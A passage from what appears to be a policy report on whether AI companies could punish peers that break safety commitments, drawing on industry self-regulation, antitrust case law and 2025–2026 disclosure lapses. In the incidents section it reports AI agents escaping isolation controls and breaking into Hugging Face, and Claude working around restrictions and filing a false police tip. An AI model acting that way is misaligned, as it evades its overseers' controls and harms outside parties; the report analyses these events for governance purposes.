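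| FINRA and brokers | The right to do business with the public | Partly: a hearing officer sits with people from the industry; the SEC can review the result | Yes: compulsory membership | Mostly individuals; also firms | Only by leaving the business |
| ABPI and Roche | Information, influence and good standing | Yes for the breach; the association's board chose the penalty | Yes: law on advertising medicines | Large multinational | Easy, and the company left |

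None of the five conditions is present in every case. The Clearing House had no independent judge and hardly any state support, but it could withhold something a troubled bank needed within days. The ABPI provided little that was essential to its members, but it had a detailed code and a separate body to rule on breaches, which was apparently enough for a suspension. More severe penalties seem to require either a vital benefit that the association can withhold or the power of the state.

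The most severe penalties also tended to fall on individuals, while their organisations remained members. Philadelphia Electric stayed in INPO but lost its president and chief executive. The Clearing House was willing to save the Mercantile National if its directors resigned. FINRA bars many more individuals than it expels firms. Removing managers lets an association keep the member. It may also punish the people who made the decision, whereas expulsion mostly affects colleagues and shareholders who did not.

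A group of AI companies could ask a member to replace the executive who had approved a release without the promised tests, but a profitable company would probably refuse, especially if the executive was its founder. By contrast, Philadelphia Electric's board acted when its plant was shut, and the Mercantile National was days from collapse. Dismissing the executive also might not repair the industry's reputation, judging by Paruchuri and Misangyi's study of accounting scandals.

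In every example, punishment also depended on someone with access to the facts. INPO and the Clearing House could inspect their members, but outside engineers exposed the sleeping operators. A former Roche employee brought the complaint against the company, and anonymous complainants reported Abbott and Novo Nordisk. Even a coalition with a good judge and strong penalties will punish few breaches if people inside the companies keep quiet.

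### Why these successes are a selected sample

This section includes only associations that punished a member, so its cases can show that peer enforcement is possible but not how often it happens. Suppose that 100 industries had independent complaints bodies and that only three ever suspended a large member. Someone who studied only those three might conclude that appointing an independent body is the solution, because they would not see the 97 industries that had one and never suspended a large member.

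Researchers also tend to cite the same few examples. *Wall Street as Community of Fate*, a law article proposing self-regulation to control financial risk, opens with a quotation from Neil Gunningham and Joseph Rees. They name nuclear power and chemicals as the best examples of industries that believed their survival depended on some form of self-control. The chemical industry is a doubtful model of enforcement, however.

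Yue and Ingram likewise chose the Clearing House to answer scholars who doubted that self-regulation could work. It was the largest of more than 200 clearing houses in the country, and its members were unusually close. Yue and Ingram acknowledge that similar arrangements become harder as an industry spreads beyond one community, and that no nationwide clearing house emerged.

More broadly, however, Bowen (2019) points to growing evidence that industry-led schemes too often fail to solve the problems they are meant to address. The deadly collapse of Rana Plaza, a factory in Bangladesh that an industry programme had certified, was one of the scandals behind public scepticism of such schemes.

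Andrew King, who co-wrote the studies of Responsible Care, compared several self-regulatory programmes, including failures, and concluded that they need credible sanctions, transparency, third-party verification and outsiders who know enough to tell good programmes from bad ones. Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* reports his view that self-governance will succeed only if those outsiders reward effective programmes and punish ineffective ones.

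INPO hides its grades from the public, so it fits this list only in part. The insurer, NEIL, and the regulator may have served as its informed outsiders, since NEIL could see the grades and INPO told the regulator about serious problems at particular plants. Their involvement also makes it hard to say how much INPO contributed to the industry's later improvement. American nuclear plants had far fewer emergency shutdowns in 2010 than in the 1980s, but federal inspectors were visiting the same plants throughout, and every owner had seen what an accident did to Three Mile Island.

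## What competition law lets rivals do to one another

The New York Clearing House could ruin a bank by refusing it credit. American competition law can make such punishment illegal, and the most damaging sanctions carry the greatest legal risk. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade", which courts interpret to mean unreasonable restraints. A group boycott can break this law even if the participants believe the target deserved it. A target that wins in court can recover three times its losses.

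Courts judge most agreements by the rule of reason, examining the market to decide whether the agreement harms competition overall. They treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing, as illegal *per se*, so nobody has to prove that the agreement harmed competition, and the defendants cannot justify it by its benefits. A coalition planning a sanction therefore needs to know which test a court would apply, which it can mostly work out from three Supreme Court cases.

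### Dressmakers, stockbrokers and stationers

The Fashion Originators' Guild of America had almost everything a coalition needs to enforce a code. Its 176 members made women's clothes and objected to other manufacturers copying their designs, which neither copyright nor patents protected. The Guild refused to supply shops that sold copies. About 12,000 retailers agreed to cooperate, more than half of them only because of this threat. The Guild sent its members white cards naming the cooperating shops and red cards naming the others. It also employed shoppers to inspect stock, ran trial and appeal tribunals to judge whether dresses were copies, and audited its own members' books. Members who sold to a shop named on a red card faced heavy fines. The Guild imposed one of $1,500 and announced that the next would be $5,000.

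In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC*, the U.S. Supreme Court (1941) upheld an order to stop these practices. Guild members sold more than 60% of women's garments with a wholesale price of $10.75 or more, so most shops needed to buy from them. The Guild argued that the boycott protected manufacturers, workers, retailers and consumers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had declined to hear much of the Guild's evidence for this, and the Court found no error in that because the Guild's aim was to destroy a competing kind of business. The Guild had also used its power for purposes unrelated to copying, such as limiting the discounts its members could give.

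The next case involved Harold Silver's two securities firms in Dallas, which did not belong to the New York Stock Exchange but relied on private telephone lines to firms that did. In February 1959 the Exchange ordered its members to cut the lines. Silver telephoned, wrote and travelled to New York to ask why, but officials repeatedly told him that the Exchange did not disclose its reasons. According to the lawsuit, one of his firms soon stopped operating.

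The New York Stock Exchange ordered its members to cut their direct telephone lines to Harold Silver, a securities dealer who was not a member. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court called this a group boycott that would normally be illegal per se. The Exchange had a possible defence because federal securities law required it to police its members, including their dealings with outsiders. But the Court held that this duty did not justify cutting Silver off without telling him the charges or letting him answer them.

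In 1978 Northwest Wholesale Stationers, a purchasing cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops, expelled one of its members, Pacific Stationery, without notice, explanation or a hearing. The cooperative later said that Pacific had broken the cooperative's bylaws by not reporting a change of ownership. Pacific believed that the other members were punishing it for running a wholesale business. It could still buy from the cooperative at the same price as members, but it lost its share of the profits, which had come to about $10,000 that year, or a little over 0.1% of Pacific's $7.6 million in sales.

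In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), an appeals court had ruled that a cooperative's expulsion of Pacific was illegal per se because Pacific had received no hearing. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling. It reasoned that cooperatives have to enforce reasonable rules to work, and that losing membership does not usually damage competition. Courts should therefore judge an expulsion by its effects unless the group has market power or controls something that firms need to compete. Pacific had not shown that the cooperative had either.

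The Court also explained that competition law does not require a hearing. The hearing mattered in Silver's case only because the Exchange was relying on a securities law to excuse a boycott. FINRA has a statutory duty to discipline brokers, but the Frontier Model Forum has no such duty towards AI developers. A fair hearing would not excuse its members if they organised an illegal boycott, and skipping the hearing would not make an ordinary expulsion illegal. A hearing would still help in practice, because it would leave a record of what the expelled company had done. Without that record, the company could more easily persuade a court that its competitors had used the rules as a pretext, as Pacific claimed.

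### The main difference in EU law

EU law has a similar ban, in Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, but with a written exception. Competitors may keep a restrictive agreement if they can prove that it improves products or promotes technical progress, that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, that the restriction is indispensable and that enough competition remains. In Europe, a coalition could argue that excluding a careless developer had made AI products better for customers, and the court would have to consider that argument, though the coalition would need evidence for it.

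Fair procedure also matters more in Europe. In the European Super League case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled against football's governing bodies, which had threatened to punish clubs and players for joining a rival competition. The court held that bodies with that much power over a market need transparent, objective and proportionate criteria for using it. An AI coalition that controlled access to something essential would probably need to publish rules before it could safely exclude anyone in Europe.

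### Which sanctions AI companies could risk

Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to joint action. If Anthropic criticises OpenAI on its own initiative, or Microsoft ends a contract for its own reasons, there is no agreement that could violate Section 1, although a dominant company acting alone can face other rules. The table rates sanctions that several companies agree to impose. The ratings are inferences from the cases, not rulings about AI companies.

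| Joint sanction | Risk in the US | What could raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Public criticism | Low | The critics also press customers or suppliers to drop the company |
| Loss of a coalition's logo | Low | Customers refuse to buy products without the logo |
| Suspension or expulsion | Fairly low | Membership brings something that a developer needs in order to compete |
| Loss of shared security information | Moderate | The company cannot get the information elsewhere |
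| Refusal of computing power or cloud services | High | The suppliers together control most of the market |

In Pacific's case, the U.S. Supreme Court listed earlier boycotts it had condemned outright, and several resemble rungs on this ladder. One group denied a manufacturer a certificate its product needed. The Associated Press denied competitors important sources of news, the nearest parallel to withholding warnings about jailbreaks. Another group cut off a shop's wholesale supplies, much as cloud companies could cut off a developer's computing power.

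It would be easy to allege that the Forum has market power, since its six members include several of the world's leading developers. A large developer could probably compete without the Forum's warnings, because it can look for flaws in its own models and buy security advice. But it does need computing power, which three members (Amazon, Google and Microsoft) sell. If those three jointly refused to supply a developer that had skipped its safety tests, their good motive would not in itself be a defence.

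Whether a sanction is legal also depends on the promise it enforces. A rule that members must test their models and publish the results leaves them free to compete on price, quality and speed. A joint promise to delay new models restricts what they sell, so the promise itself may be illegal, and punishing a company for breaking it would add to the legal risk. The Seoul commitments avoid some of this risk because each company sets its own thresholds.

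### The Global Alliance for Responsible Media

A lawsuit can also end a coalition long before a court decides whether the coalition did anything wrong. The World Federation of Advertisers (WFA) created the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) in 2019, after a gunman used Facebook to livestream his attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. Advertisers did not want their brands to appear next to such material. GARM gave them shared definitions of harmful content and voluntary standards for where to place advertisements. In its closing statement, the federation credited GARM with cutting the share of advertisements beside illegal or harmful content from 6.1% in 2020 to 1.7% in 2023 (WFA, 2024).

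Many advertisers reduced their spending on Twitter after Elon Musk bought it in 2022 and renamed it X. In August 2024 X sued the federation and several large companies in Texas, alleging that they had used GARM to organise a boycott. MLex's *X Corp. says advertisers can't dodge US group boycott claims* (2025) reports that X argued GARM's rules required members to agree in advance to act together. The federation closed GARM within days of the lawsuit. It denied the allegations but said they had significantly drained the small nonprofit's resources.

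Nineteen months later, on 26 March 2026, Judge Jane Boyle dismissed X's case against the advertisers because X had not shown any harm of the kind that competition law covers, according to Reuters' *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Musk's X Corp accusing advertisers of illegal boycott* (2026). The law firm Simpson Thacher (2026), which defended Tyson Foods, quotes her conclusion that X had complained only that "its customers collectively chose X's competitors over X". X cannot file the same claims again unless an appeal succeeds.

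X and the federation settled in July 2026 and said they were resetting their relationship (Holt, *X and an advertising trade group settle a legal dispute*, 2026). X continued its case against ten advertisers in the Fifth Circuit federal appeals court, and the US Justice Department sided with X in August (MediaPost, *DOJ Backs Musk Push To Revive Case Against Advertisers*, 2026). The advertisers, including Mars, CVS and Nestlé, have asked the court to uphold the dismissal of the case (Law360, *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit*). The appeal was apparently still pending at the start of December 2026.

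The American Antitrust Institute also disagrees with the judge's reasoning. Its brief, summarised in *AAI Urges Fifth Circuit to Clarify Antitrust Injury Doctrine*, supports neither side. It argues that the judge confused whether X had suffered the right kind of harm with whether the alleged boycott had damaged competition at all. The institute thinks X has adequately alleged the right kind of harm, and takes no position on whether the boycott damaged competition.

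The dismissal would offer an AI coalition little protection. In *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant*, Yun (2026) interprets the ruling as holding that a boycott causes its target legal injury only if the target's competitors take part. The advertisers were X's customers, but every Forum member that voted for a sanction would be a competitor of the accused company, so the members could not use this defence.

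A lawsuit raises c, the cost of leading, in the condition for punishing. X said it lost billions of dollars in revenue, according to PYMNTS. Suppose a punished AI company could claim a loss of $1 billion and had only a 1% chance of winning. Because a winning plaintiff receives triple damages, the expected cost to the punishers would be $30 million before legal fees, or ten times the Forum's revenue in 2025.

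### Proposals to change the law for AI companies

During 2026, AI companies and some senators sought exemptions from competition law. In July, Senators Banks, a Republican, and Schiff, a Democrat, backed a bill that would give developers a narrow exemption for sharing information about threats (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). Senators also tried to add an AI exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

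Companies asked for much more. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". AI companies also approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The headline indicates that the administration suspected them of trying to keep out competitors. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that requested both safety regulation and an exemption (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

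None of these proposals, as reported, deals with punishment. The Banks–Schiff exemption would protect companies that warn each other about an attack, but apparently not companies that agree to stop warning a member that broke a commitment. An exemption for a joint slowdown might cover sanctions against a company that didn't slow down, depending on its wording. If it didn't cover sanctions, companies could lawfully agree to slow down but would risk a lawsuit if they jointly punished a company that didn't.

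Critics see competition law mainly as an excuse. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, is less hostile to the companies but also thinks existing law leaves them more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

Most of the specialists surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, although many wanted guidance from the agencies. The survey asked about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. One respondent said that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan they propose. Such a letter doesn't change the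 law, so the department can respond to a specific proposal without waiting for Congress.

Another respondent said the legal risk should be taken seriously because courts may not be allowed to weigh safety against lost competition at all under the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers*. The engineers had banned competitive bidding among themselves and argued that cheap work would endanger the public, but the Court rejected this defence. The government's support for X adds to the risk because it suggests the current administration would have little sympathy for companies that jointly cut off a competitor.

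Both views are partly right, because they fit different sanctions. Competition law is a real barrier to jointly refusing a company computing power, and it gives companies good reason to be careful about withholding security information. But it is a poor excuse for saying nothing about a missing system card or for having no published procedure for suspending a member. The British drug industry's association has repeatedly suspended large member companies under a competition law much like the EU's. If the Forum's members think a similar procedure would be illegal in the United States, they could ask the Justice Department about a proposed one.

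## How AI companies kept their promises and how their peers reacted to breaches

Competition law leaves each AI company free to criticise a rival on its own. Since 2023, many signers have published evidence of only part of what they promised, and several have released important models without the reports they had agreed to provide. Most complaints came from outsiders. Employees of rival companies objected openly in one prominent case, but there seems to be no public record of a coalition punishing a member.

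### How far signers kept the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies that signed the White House commitments on 30 indicators, using what each had published by 31 December 2024. A company got one point for each indicator that its own documents showed it had met. The average score was 52%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, scored lowest, at 13%.

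Some points were easy to earn. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helped advertise them. Fourteen got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they made no audio or image models. Other promises were harder to keep. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested their models for every type of risk named in the pledge, and eight companies scored zero on their promise to reward outsiders who report flaws.

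Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, each earning two of the three available points.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74% against 41% for the other ten signers. The Forum may have raised their scores, since it publishes technical reports partly to help companies meet voluntary commitments. But it admits only companies with a record of safety work, so its members may have scored well before they joined. The commitments also fit them better, because they all develop large models, whereas some of the other signers mainly build products on models they buy.

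Early signing could also explain the scores. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. But six of the seven July signers belong to the Forum, so it is almost impossible to separate early signing from Forum membership as an explanation. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, although one company is very little evidence. None of this is evidence of peer enforcement, since the Forum has announced no penalty for its members to fear.

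### What scoring by disclosure misses

A company that scored zero for weight security may still have excellent security that it doesn't publicize, and Wang and colleagues accept that too much openness could help an attacker. Only one of the eight commitments requires companies to publish anything. The 52% average is the share of indicators for which there was public evidence, so actual compliance could be higher.

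It could also be lower. The researchers used only what companies had published about themselves, not leaks or press reports. They also gave credit for a step in the right direction even when the company's other actions contradicted it. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms makes child sexual exploitation harder to detect.

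Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator and at first agreed on 76% of the 480 judgments. They blamed much of the disagreement on the wording of the commitments. They disagreed this often even though they had no commercial interest in the result and had already broken the text into smaller questions. A company accused by a competitor of breaking a commitment would have at least as much to dispute.

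The method also gives little weight to timing. A safety report released weeks after its model received full credit if it appeared by the end of 2024. Google scored 77% on this basis, and three months later it released a new flagship model without a model card.

### Promises that companies loosened

Companies can also change a promise before they have to keep it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June. Its reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds. All four belong to the Frontier Model Forum, Google DeepMind through its parent company.

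Anthropic replaced a commitment to pause unilaterally with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors were doing. OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a competitor behaved less carefully. Google DeepMind had in effect dropped the pause commitments it had made in earlier versions of its framework, and Meta had also retreated. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

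Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risks and that several of its seven reviewers share its concerns, so it is not a neutral observer. The grades depend heavily on the reviewers' judgment because the institute set no fixed weights for the indicators. Four of the nine companies did not answer its survey. The finding about weakened pledges is more reliable than the grades because anyone can check it by comparing old safety frameworks with new ones.

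These changes are debatable as breaches, since the Seoul commitments do not forbid a company from revising its framework. But signers promised to hold back a model that exceeds their risk thresholds, and that promise has no exception for competitors' behaviour. A framework under which a company only considers a pause is hard to reconcile with that promise.

According to the index, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) had no published safety framework two years after both promised one in Seoul. A missing framework is about as easy to verify as a missing system card, but there appears to be no public record of another signer complaining about it.

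The four Forum members are poorly placed to complain about each other's frameworks, because each has loosened its own and would have reason to fear a strict precedent.

### Four incidents

The best-known disputes since 2025 are about missing reports and about AI agents that acted outside their limits.

| Incident | Promise in question | Who objected publicly | Response by the Frontier Model Forum |
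|---|---|---|---|
| Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, March 2025 | White House and Seoul promises to report on testing | Outside experts and 60 UK lawmakers | No public record found |
| xAI releases Grok 4 without a system card, July 2025 | Seoul promise to be open about testing | Individual researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic | No public record found; xAI is not a member |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, July 2026 | None clearly; perhaps the Seoul promise to assess risks during development | The state of California, which sued | No public record found |
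| Anthropic reports unintended actions on real websites, October 2026 | None clearly | Police in Philadelphia | No public record found |

### Google's late model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and advertised it as the leader on common benchmarks. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, concluded that the model almost certainly fell under the White House pledge. Even the pledge's narrow July wording would cover it, because Google said the model was ahead of everything else on the market.

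Google replied that it had tested the model before release and that the documentation was "forthcoming". It published a six-page card about three weeks after the launch and a longer report in late June. Google called the early release a preview and said in May that the full report would come with the final version. Neither pledge sets a publication date, so Google could argue that a late report still met them.

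In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the activist group PauseAI, that accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust". The signers wanted Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish its safety reports on a fixed timetable, and name the outside testers. Meeting these requests would have made any later breach much easier to prove.

Google denied breaking its commitments. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that a company spokesperson said the UK's AI Security Institute was among the model's testers. In April, Google had not answered when asked whether the institute had tested it.

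None of the critics quoted in the two articles worked for a rival developer. Rivals had a commercial reason to accuse Google, which was claiming to have overtaken them, but some had similar problems. OpenAI had published the system card for its Deep Research tool weeks late, and it said it would not publish one for GPT-4.1, which it did not consider a frontier model. Researchers also criticised Meta's card for Llama 4 as too brief. Half of the Forum's members therefore faced complaints about their safety reports in the first half of 2025.

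The other three were Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft. Google was an investor in Anthropic, and Microsoft was an investor in OpenAI, which had made similar omissions. Any of them may have complained to Google privately. They may also have expected no benefit from complaining, since few customers choose a model by reading its safety report.

### xAI and Grok 4

Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card. It had signed the Seoul commitments but not the White House ones, and it did not belong to the Forum, so no coalition could have expelled it.

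This time employees of competitors did object in their own names. TechCrunch reported that Boaz Barak, a computer scientist working at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the release "reckless". Marks conceded that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had problems with their releases, but argued that all three at least tested their models and documented the results.

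Barak expected readers to suspect his motives. He wrote that he had been reluctant to comment because he worked for a competitor, and insisted that he was not motivated by competition. The apparel firms that proposed an alliance against sweatshops had met the same distrust. Criticism from a named researcher may be more believable than criticism from a company, because the researcher has his own professional reputation and would gain less if xAI lost sales.

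The posts required no vote or legal review, and they committed neither OpenAI nor Anthropic to anything. Based on the experiments on punishment, we would expect anger in companies to take this form. The posts count as a peer sanction only loosely, since the critics spoke for themselves. There is no public record of either company issuing a formal complaint.

Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, responded that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. This answered the charge that xAI had done no testing, but not that it had published nothing about it. xAI released a model card in August, about six weeks after the launch. The criticism may have sped up the release, but xAI may already have been planning to publish one.

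Companies may have been gentler with Google than with xAI because Google was a fellow member of the Forum and xAI was not, but two cases are too few to tell, and they also differed in other ways. Google had published a card within three weeks, while xAI had published nothing when the researchers objected. Musk and OpenAI were also fighting each other in court.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being instructed to. OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards to measure their hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the agents got past the controls meant to isolate them and also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

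It is hard to identify a joint promise that OpenAI broke. The White House commitments require testing before release, and the break-in happened during a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. The commitments also require companies to protect unreleased weights, but the published accounts describe a model breaking in, not anyone stealing a model's weights. Most of OpenAI's promises to other companies and governments did not cover harm a model might do while its developer was still testing it.

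The Seoul commitments come closer, since signers agreed to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during training where appropriate. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted the company had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. A critic could call that a failure to assess the risk. OpenAI could answer that it was assessing the risk when the incident occurred, and it could also point to the words "where appropriate".

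OpenAI did restrict its own training. By mid-August it had paused about two weeks of training and put its largest training run on hold, partly because of separate worries about the hacking ability of its next model, Astra. It also required closer monitoring when training its most capable models, which added roughly 20% to the computing power needed. These measures must have burdened OpenAI far more than losing its Forum membership would have.

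Other responses came from bodies that are not OpenAI's peers, so they are not peer sanctions. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published a brief investigation in August. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, the Los Angeles Times reported, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

There is no public record of the Forum criticising OpenAI or restricting its membership. In November, the Forum quoted an OpenAI official when it announced a new framework for rating jailbreaks, so OpenAI evidently remained in good standing. No rival developer seems to have publicly accused OpenAI of breaking a joint commitment either. This silence is weaker evidence of leniency than the silence about Google's model card, because it was less clear that OpenAI had broken a commitment.

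### Anthropic's unintended actions

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, its own account of misbehaving models. Its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

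In one case in July, a Claude model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune reported that the tip was marked as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

Again, no joint promise clearly applies. The White House pledge includes sharing information about risks, and Anthropic published what it had found. The police objected to how long this took, but the pledge sets no deadline for reporting an incident. Signers will have to agree on what counts as late before they can punish late disclosure.

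We found no public record of a rival developer or the Forum criticising Anthropic. By October, OpenAI and Anthropic had both admitted that their models had acted on other organisations' systems without permission, although the break-in at Hugging Face was much more serious. Neither was in a strong position to demand the other's suspension. Punishment would also have discouraged both from reporting the next incident.

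### How many breaches drew a response?

The two incidents of 2026 say little about how often peers punish a breach, because it is unclear whether a breach occurred. Missing and inadequate documents provide a better sample:

- Google's late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro
- OpenAI's late card for Deep Research
- OpenAI's decision to publish no card for GPT-4.1
- Meta's brief card for Llama 4
- xAI's missing card for Grok 4
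- Mistral's missing safety framework
- Z.ai's missing safety framework

Rivals' employees prominently and publicly criticised one of these seven cases, and no coalition is known to have punished a company for any of them. The sample contains only cases that journalists or graders noticed, and the companies would dispute some of them. For example, OpenAI had a reasonable defence over GPT-4.1, since the September wording of the White House pledge covers only a signer's best model so far. Without the three most debatable cases (GPT-4.1, Llama 4 and Deep Research), the rate of open criticism would rise to one in four, but there would still be no known suspensions.

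This only weakly supports the prediction that criticism is more common than suspension, since there was so little of either. It also counts against the idea that clear breaches reliably bring punishment. A non-expert can check whether Mistral has published a safety framework, so breaches seem to go unpunished because nobody has a reason to object, rather than because evidence is lacking.

The count leaves out any private pressure, such as a complaint at a Forum meeting about Google's delay. Such pressure cannot reassure the public or warn other companies, which is a large part of why a coalition would punish a member.

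### Matching an offender instead of punishing it

Since April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out how the company handles severe risks, has allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival drops its own. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, but the 2025 version is apparently still the latest published text. *Path to Astra*, an OpenAI post from 1 September, still linked to the announcement of that version.

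The clause concerns models that reach one of OpenAI's two highest levels of dangerous capability, "High" and "Critical", in a field such as hacking. If another developer releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in the same field. It must first confirm rigorously that the rival has done this, and then meet three conditions:

- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
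- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

The argument for the clause is sensible. If criminals can already get help with an attack from a rival's model, OpenAI prevents less harm by refusing to help them, but its safeguards still cost money and inconvenience legitimate users.

Matching also avoids the second-order free-rider problem, because the company that responds saves money instead of spending it. Suppose each of six companies can spend 4 on safeguards, and each company's safeguards create public trust worth 1.5 to every company, including itself. If all six comply, each receives 6 × 1.5 = 9 and pays 4, for a net gain of 5.

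| Companies that have dropped their safeguards | Result for each company that dropped them | Result for each company that kept them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 5 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0 | – |

When everyone complies, each company's result is 5. The first company to drop its safeguards raises its result to 7.5. If a second company does the same, it improves its own result from 3.5 to 6, and the first company's result falls to 6. The first company is worse off than when everyone complied only once a third company drops its safeguards. By then, the three companies that kept their promise are left with 0.5 each, so they have lost far more than the first company has.

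A fine or suspension mainly hurts the company that broke the commitment, but if other companies respond by breaking it too, everyone is harmed, including the public. Such responses can also spread until hardly any company keeps the commitment, much as contributions dwindled in Fehr and Gächter's experiment when players could not punish each other.

OpenAI's conditions are meant to prevent that outcome, and they would limit the damage if the company applied them strictly. But they also weaken the deterrent, because an offender has little to fear if OpenAI relaxes its safeguards only when this makes almost no difference to overall risk. And if every company promised only to stay somewhat safer than the least safe developer, then each time that developer became more careless, the others could too without breaking their promise.

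OpenAI would also decide for itself whether it had met the conditions. Its internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. The framework also directs the group to consider the risk from other developers' models whenever it judges whether a planned release is safe enough. A rival's carelessness could therefore influence an ordinary release decision without OpenAI invoking the clause or making the public acknowledgement it requires.

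The trigger also differs from that of a peer sanction, because the rival need not have broken a promise. A developer that had never signed any pledge could give OpenAI grounds to relax its safeguards by releasing a dangerous model. Several companies in the Future of Life Institute's index had no safety framework in June 2026, so one of them could plausibly do this once its models become capable enough.

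The clause could support enforcement in one respect. To show that its safeguards were still stronger than the rival's, OpenAI would probably have to name the rival and describe what was wrong with its model. None of the seven cases above produced such a detailed public accusation from a competitor. There seems to be no public record of OpenAI using the clause.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics noticed the clause as soon as it appeared. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers later argued that the problem extends to all the developers, because companies do not have to apply their frameworks strictly when competitors have laxer practices. The reviewers expect this to encourage a race to the bottom. OpenAI tried to avoid such a race by requiring itself to keep its safeguards stronger than its rival's, but this requirement only slows the race and does not set a minimum standard.

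Companies have attached similar conditions to calls for restraint. By mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all expressed support for the option of slowing or pausing development. The institute points out that each call depended on several leading companies, in countries including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms that others could verify. No company committed to stopping first. These conditions are also a form of matching, but toward more caution.

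### Did the 2026 incidents hurt rivals?

Other AI companies had a reason to punish OpenAI for the break-in at Hugging Face if it damaged them, but there is little evidence that it did. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI and other leading developers faced more scrutiny after their models escaped safeguards during testing. Some of that scrutiny concerned the other developers' own models, so it does not show that OpenAI's conduct harmed them.

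Researchers used event studies to detect the chemical industry's losses, but nobody seems to have published one for either incident of 2026. Such a study would be difficult to do well. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are publicly traded, but they earn much of their money from advertising, shopping, software and other businesses. Other causes of share price changes could easily hide the effect of lost confidence in their AI models.

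There is also no clear evidence that customers left other developers because of OpenAI's agents, or that OpenAI's customers switched to those developers. California sued only OpenAI. So far, the case looks more like Deepwater Horizon, where the public blamed BP, than the chemical accidents of the late 1980s.

Spillover is more likely to come through regulation, as it did for offshore drillers after BP's accident. OpenAI used the Hugging Face incident to argue that the industry needs stronger safety and cybersecurity standards, and it called on governments to require developers to secure their systems. If legislators agree, rivals will have to meet new requirements partly because of OpenAI's failure. OpenAI may sincerely believe that the industry needs these standards, but a company in its position also benefits when people see its failure as an industry problem.

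Government restrictions on one AI developer can quickly spread to another, as an earlier episode shows. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its model Fable 5 on national security grounds, and similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model, according to the Future of Life Institute. Officials were reacting to the models' capabilities, not to a broken promise, but companies with similarly capable models evidently have to expect similar treatment.

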